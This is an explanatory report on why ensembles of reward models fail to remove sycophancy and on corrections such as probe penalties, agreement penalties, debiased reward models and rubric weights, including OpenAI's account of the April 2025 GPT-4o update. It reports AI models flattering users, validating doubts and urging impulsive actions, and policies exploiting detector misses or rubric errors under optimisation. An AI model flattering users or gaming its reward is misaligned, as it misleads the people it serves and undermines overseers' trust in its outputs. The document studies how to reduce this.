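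A panel's effective number of independent votes can also rise as the panel gets worse. In a controlled test with ten judges, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a group of judges easily swayed by answer order would be wrong together. As the share of altered labels grew to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority vote became less reliable. Similarly, a group of reward models that favour flattery could decide an ensemble's vote on prompts that include a user's opinion, even though the ensemble appears diverse.

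These experiments used judges that give verdicts rather than reward models that give scores, and none tested flattery. In most cases they also used the human majority's judgment as the correct answer, and on questions of flattery that majority may itself favor answers that agree with the user.

### Tests with actual reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured ensembles of reward models directly, drawing on five public models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In their first test, two small language models wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and a separate Llama-based reward model stood in for true quality. An ensemble of four members from all three families had an effective size of 1.56 on one language model's answers and 1.49 on the other's. These sizes correspond, by the formula, to average correlations of roughly 0.52 and 0.56.

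Even so, when selecting the best of 32 answers, the ensemble of four overrated its choice by less than a single DeBERTa model did: 0.80 points instead of 1.19 with the first policy, and 0.69 instead of 1.27 with the second. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test used only one group of four models on 200 prompts, so the improvement might have come from adding better models rather than from combining them.

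A second test corrected for this by trying all 31 possible combinations of the five models, this time on grade-school maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. On average over 120 test problems, selecting with all five models instead of one raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced overrating. The test then compared six ways of using the five models:

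| Rule for choosing the best of 32 | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to minimise shared error | 10.8% |

The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem out of 120, and no rule, including the penalty and the more elaborate ones, was clearly better or worse than the mean. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, which left the rules few correct answers to choose from. Still, on 32 of the 120 problems the mean selected a wrong answer when at least one correct answer was available, so a better rule could have scored much higher.

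Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much quality a selection could lose, based on a sample of checked answers. With 80 pairs of answers, this limit was 1 in all 855 cases they tried, which made it useless because quality on the maths problems is either 0 or 1. The estimated error variance was small, typically 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs added 0.61. They calculate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

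### Measuring shared error with another reward model

When researchers use a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality and subtract its score from every member's score, they also subtract its errors, so the same errors appear in every member's result. Afrin and Shihab show that if the stand-in's errors are independent of the members' errors, they look exactly like error the members share, and they don't change the disagreement between members.

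The distortion can be large. If the members' errors have a true correlation of 0.3, and the stand-in's errors have the same variance as theirs, the measured correlation is (0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.65. Five members then seem to be worth 1.4 independent ones, when the true figure is 2.3. The correlation of 0.65 in the two-model test and the effective sizes of about 1.5 in the first test of four may therefore make ensembles look worse than they are. Researchers can remove the distortion by using two stand-ins whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, but Afrin and Shihab confirmed this only in simulations. They also compared two real candidates for stand-ins, built on Llama and Mistral. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

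If the stand-in model had learned the same preference for agreement as the ensemble members, the measurement would understate their bias. Subtracting its scores from theirs would cancel the shared preference, so the members would appear not to favor flattery.

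## Corrections that use information the labels lack

If raters share a preference for agreement, analysing the scores of reward models trained on their labels cannot reveal it without outside evidence or further assumptions. A correction therefore needs something new, such as a second kind of feedback, a set of answers labelled as flattering, or a program that checks arithmetic. The new information may also be biased towards agreement.

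### User feedback in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI added a new kind of feedback to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for such updates combines several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

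The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Using these clicks was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI does not define the primary signal or give any weights, and it calls the explanation an early assessment.

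A mixture like this is not an ensemble of like members. The members of an ensemble all estimate how much raters would like an answer. OpenAI's signals measure different things, so a change in their weights changes what the policy learns to do. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.3 points below a correction, while the user-feedback signal scores it 0.5 points above. If user feedback has a tenth of the weight, the combined reward tilt is

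0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22,

and mild optimisation reduces agreement. Once user feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight, the tilt is positive and mild optimisation increases agreement. Training five reward models on the clicks instead of one would give a better estimate of the 0.5, but it wouldn't change the sign of the result.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests relied partly on the same information as the new signal. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. If people tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, such a test favours a sycophantic model for the same reason that training does. OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts also looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.

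Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

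In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Waiting adds some information, because users may discover that advice they liked was bad. But many never will, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to a model that had taken their side. A measure based on repeat use could therefore reward flattery too.

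### Penalising signs of sycophancy

A more direct correction is the penalty from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman trained its probe, a one-layer classifier that reads a reward model's activations, on answers that carried a label for sycophantic or non-sycophantic. With R for the original reward and S for the probe's output, which is positive for sycophantic answers, the corrected reward is

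R − aS.

They chose the weight a so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward between answers to the same prompt.

The main test used feedback on 300 poems. A chat model commented on each poem once without knowing the user's opinion, once after the user said "I really like the poem" and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The researchers calculated how often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did so when the user disliked it. Under best-of-n with up to 32 answers, selecting by the original 13-billion-parameter reward model widened this gap as n grew, while selecting by the corrected reward narrowed it.

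This test doesn't require knowing how much praise a poem deserves, because whether the user likes the poem should not change the verdict. But the test misses flattery that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, so a model that called every poem a masterpiece would have a gap of zero.

The probe's labels also differ from preference labels because they record whether an answer is sycophantic. A rater who enjoys an agreeable answer may still be able to recognise it as sycophantic. However, the probe can use only distinctions that the reward model represents internally, and when Fein and colleagues removed an agreement direction from five reward models, the models lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. The probe study leaves the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

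### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

The researchers in the poem experiment were free to choose the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues derive it from the requirement that training must not make the policy agree with a false belief more often than the starting model does. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

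Their Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one such policy. Ordinary training reaches it if developers subtract a fixed amount c from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief:

c = max(0, (1/s) × ln(M₁ / M₀)).

Here, s is the optimisation strength, M₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, and a penalty of c divides them by e^(s·c). The formula above gives the value of c at which the two effects cancel. If training already favours corrections, no penalty is needed, so c is zero. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change how the policy chooses among agreeing answers or among corrections.

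In the earlier example, raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.405 points higher, and training at strength 5 raises agreement from 30% to 76%. The formula gives a penalty of c = 0.405, which keeps agreement at 30%. A developer who wanted agreement below 30% would need a larger penalty.

Calculating c for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that applies to all prompts containing a false belief and prevents average agreement from rising. Suppose agreeing answers lead by 0.6 points on half of the prompts and by 0.2 on the other half, again with a starting rate of 30% and strength 5. A penalty of about 0.44 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

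The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it, and checking these two conditions is harder than writing the formula. To detect endorsement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier or a probe like the one above. They warn that endorsement can be implicit or conveyed through selective framing, and that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. Establishing that the belief is false is a separate task that requires knowledge the raters may not have had.

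Even a fairly good detector can fail under strong optimisation. If the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers in the 60% example, those answers keep their lead of 0.405 points while the rest lose it.

| | Strength 5 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without a penalty | 76% | 99.9% |
| Agreement with a perfect detector | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement when the detector misses a tenth | 42% | 99% |

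Answers that the detector misses make up nearly half of the remaining agreement at strength 5 and almost all of it at strength 20. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction on a real policy, so it is unclear how quickly one would learn to give such answers during training.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore a cue

Two other methods change what the reward model learns, so that its score needs no correction afterwards. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier tries to guess from the reward model's activations which of two answers contains a sycophantic cue. The reward model's training objective is roughly

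I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − w × I(predicted preference; cue),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and w sets the strength of the correction. In practice, the reward model learns to predict the raters' choices while making the classifier's job harder.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents CARD, a method that separates the cue from everything else before training the reward model. CARD uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text and then reconstructs it. One part of the compressed version may depend on the cue, and training pushes the other part to be statistically independent of it. The reward model learns only from the independent part.

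Both tests insert the phrase "Yes, you are right." into existing preference data. Ng and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer, and the correct answer is always the preferred one. In training, the phrase opened 80% of the preferred answers to users who were right and 20% of the rejected answers to users who were wrong, so it usually marked a correct answer. The researchers then changed these proportions in the test data, so that in some versions the phrase mostly accompanied wrong answers. Across these versions, an ordinary reward model's lowest accuracy was 47%, slightly below chance, and CARD's was 63%.

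The information-theoretic method did well in a similar test. In the hardest setting, the phrase appeared in 80% of the training examples, on the preferred answer 70% of the time. Adding it to the rejected answers in the test data reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, but the corrected model's only from 87.2% to 86.2%. When the phrase appeared in 20% of the examples, again on the preferred answer 70% of the time, the corrected model scored 85.1% on the modified answers, while a method that compresses the reward model's activations without any information about the cue scored 86.6%.

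These are good results for ignoring a stock phrase, but weak evidence about the flattery that raters like. Both tests count the original labels as correct, so they also treat the raters' own preference for agreement, if they had one, as correct. The researchers also inserted the cue themselves, so they know exactly where it is. Real sycophancy often has no fixed wording, and someone would have to label it, which again requires a reliable detector.

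Unlike a stock phrase, agreement with the user also carries information about whether an answer is correct. If users are right 80% of the time, answers that agree with them are usually correct, and an accurate reward model should score those answers higher on average. Making the score independent of agreement would remove this legitimate advantage too. The score should be independent of agreement only after accounting for whether the user's belief is true, so a developer needs to know which beliefs are true to train for this.

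Ng and colleagues also prove a result that uses differences between raters and doesn't need the cue to be labelled. If the data record who made each judgment, and each rater's judgments depend on only some features of the answers, it is possible in theory to recover the features that all the raters use. These are the right features to keep if every rater uses all the relevant ones and no irrelevant feature influences every rater. A few raters who were indifferent to agreement could be enough, in principle, to identify it as irrelevant. If every rater liked agreement even slightly, the method would keep it, and Ng and colleagues state that such a factor would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. Their experiments cover only the case with a labelled cue.

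### A rubric with visible weights

Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model that follows written rules, but *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI labeller can favour agreement, as human raters do.

The researchers started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave. With Claude's help, they turned it into 329 scoring items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each received the full constitution and ranked candidate answers by how well they followed it. Each model also scored the answers on the 89 items. The researchers then defined the reward as a weighted sum of these scores, choosing the weights that best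 predicted the model's rankings.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so its reward was higher for sycophantic answers when the other scores were equal. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's result should be interpreted cautiously, because each weight in the sum depends on what the other 88 items already account for, and because Gemma produced both the rankings and the scores. But an ordinary reward model fitted to the same rankings could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

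The sycophancy item uses information that the rankings lack. An early version looked for features such as praise, which may be deserved. The final version compares a model's answer with a new one that the same model writes after the researchers' software removes the user's opinion from the prompt. A grader then records how far the judgment moved towards what the user wanted to hear, from 0 (no meaningful shift) to 4 (a complete shift). A second item, "performative independence", records movement in the opposite direction.

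To correct the reward, the researchers subtracted both scores:

r′ = r₀ − b × σ × (shift towards the user + shift away from the user),

where r₀ is the fitted reward, σ is its standard deviation over the candidate answers, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty covers both directions, a policy can't gain by contradicting users for the sake of it.

They tested this on feedback about poems and maths solutions. For each of 1,000 texts, each model wrote five pieces of feedback, one to justify each rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers finetuned the model on the piece with the highest corrected reward. They then had the model rate new texts, once for a user who liked the text and once for a user who disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The improvement extended to written arguments, which were not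 in the training data, though some difference remained.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried constraining the signs of the weights, so that undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights or desirable ones negative weights. The rankings still determined how much each item mattered, but they could no longer cause sycophancy to be rewarded directly. The results were similar. The constraint alone is a weaker correction than the penalty, since a weight that would have been positive may become zero rather than negative. A preference for flattery might also enter through a correlated item, such as one that rewards warmth.

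Another of their experiments resembles the simulation proposed earlier, in which a researcher flips labels only towards agreement, but it used gender stereotypes instead of flattery. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a man's or a woman's name, and the researchers flipped labels only towards the stereotypical job. They finetuned five ordinary reward models of different sizes and base networks on these labels, and used each to select training answers for a policy. The more labels they flipped, the more the policies followed the stereotype. The researchers did not combine the reward models, but averaging models that had all learned the stereotype would presumably have kept it.

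The rubric-based rewards passed on much less of this bias. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently, but not for which of them benefits, so it could represent little of the stereotype. This protection would not extend to flattery, because the sycophancy item records the direction of the shift. Labels biased towards agreement could give that item a positive weight unless a sign constraint prevents this.

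All these policies learned from a fixed set of candidate answers. Reinforcement learning would search for answers that exploit errors in the rubric scores, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well the corrected reward would work in that setting.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use reinforcement learning to distil an existing reward model into a readable rubric. They name sycophancy as an example of what reward models can pick up from large, noisy datasets. A faithful rubric would reproduce that bias in words. The new information would come from the person who reads the rubric and decides that some items should not count.

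### Exact checkers and expert labels

The strongest correction from outside the labels is a program that can check the answer. If a user insists that 18 − 12 = 5, the program calculates 6 and gives no reward for 5, however pleasant the answer is. Shapira and colleagues point out that when reward comes from software tests or a proof checker, a bias towards undesirable answers results from a badly specified check rather than from anyone's preferences.

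A checker prevents sycophancy only in what it checks. An answer that gives 6 and calls the user a genius passes, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a model's praise barely changed when they changed its agreement with false claims. The ideal solution for policy training treats each prompt separately, so a reward for correct sums has no effect on feedback about poems. Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so what they learn on one kind of question can spread to others, as it did from poems and maths solutions to arguments. But that training used comparisons between two answers, so it doesn't show whether the effects of training with an exact checker would spread as far.

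Experts can judge questions that no program can, such as whether a persuasive argument for a medical myth is sound. Their labels would be less useful for correcting a bias toward supportive answers, because doctors may share that bias when asked which of two answers they prefer.

A developer could therefore ask the experts whether the user's belief is true, separately from asking which answer is better. One such judgment would apply to every answer to the prompt. A detector of endorsement can identify answers that endorse the belief, but not whether the belief is true. Adding the experts' judgment would help the agreement penalty spare answers that rightly agree with the user.

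Neither anchor covers much of what people seek approval for. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. No program can check whether someone should leave a partner, and experts may disagree about whether a first novel shows promise. Some personal questions are partly checkable. For example, if someone wants support for stopping a medicine but is wrong about the risks, an expert can correct them. The rest of the answer, including how much encouragement to give, still depends on judgment.

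Comparing a model's answers with and without the user's opinion doesn't require a correct answer, so it can be used for questions about a quarrel or a poem as easily as for arithmetic. It works only if the user has expressed an opinion and someone can separate that opinion from relevant facts in the prompt. It also misses flattery that is equally strong in both answers.

### What averaging can still add

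Ensembles become more useful once a correction accounts for the shared preference, because more of the remaining errors are the kind that averaging reduces. In an earlier example, agreeing answers led by 0.405 points, and each member's scores had larger random errors for agreeing answers than for answers that corrected the user. Because of those errors, the penalty needed is larger than the lead. At strength 5, the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.81 points for a single member and 0.49 for the mean of five.

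If the developer subtracted the 0.405 points but used only one member, training would still raise the policy's agreement from 30% to 76%. Using the mean of five members without the subtraction would raise it to 83%. With both corrections, it would reach 39%. In this example, the developer needs both to remove most of the increase.

Averaging can also make the penalty more accurate. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining sycophancy in their policies to imprecise grading, since even a large penalty can lead to the wrong choice if a sycophantic answer gets a low sycophancy score. They suggest averaging several grading passes. Suppose two answers truly differ by one point on the sycophancy scale, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. A single pass would rank them wrongly about 8% of the time. Averaging five independent passes would reduce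 that to less than 0.1%.

This would work only if the passes differed. The grader normally ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so repeating the same comparison would mostly repeat the same mistake. Using new comparison answers or graders built on other models would make the errors more independent.

Combining rankings from AI labellers in several model families might also reduce the preference for sycophancy. The sycophancy weight differed in sign between Gemma and GPT-OSS, so at least part of Gemma's preference was specific to that model. The combined weight could still be positive, depending on the size of each model's preference, so a sign constraint or a penalty would be a safer way to make sure it is negative.

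Several detectors of false agreement could also catch answers that a single detector would miss. If five detectors each miss a tenth of such answers independently, all five miss only one in 100,000. But flagging an answer whenever any detector flags it also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of legitimate answers, again independently, the five together flag about 23%. And if all five miss the same tenth, for instance because the false agreement lies in what those answers leave out, four of the detectors are redundant and strong optimisation will still find those answers.
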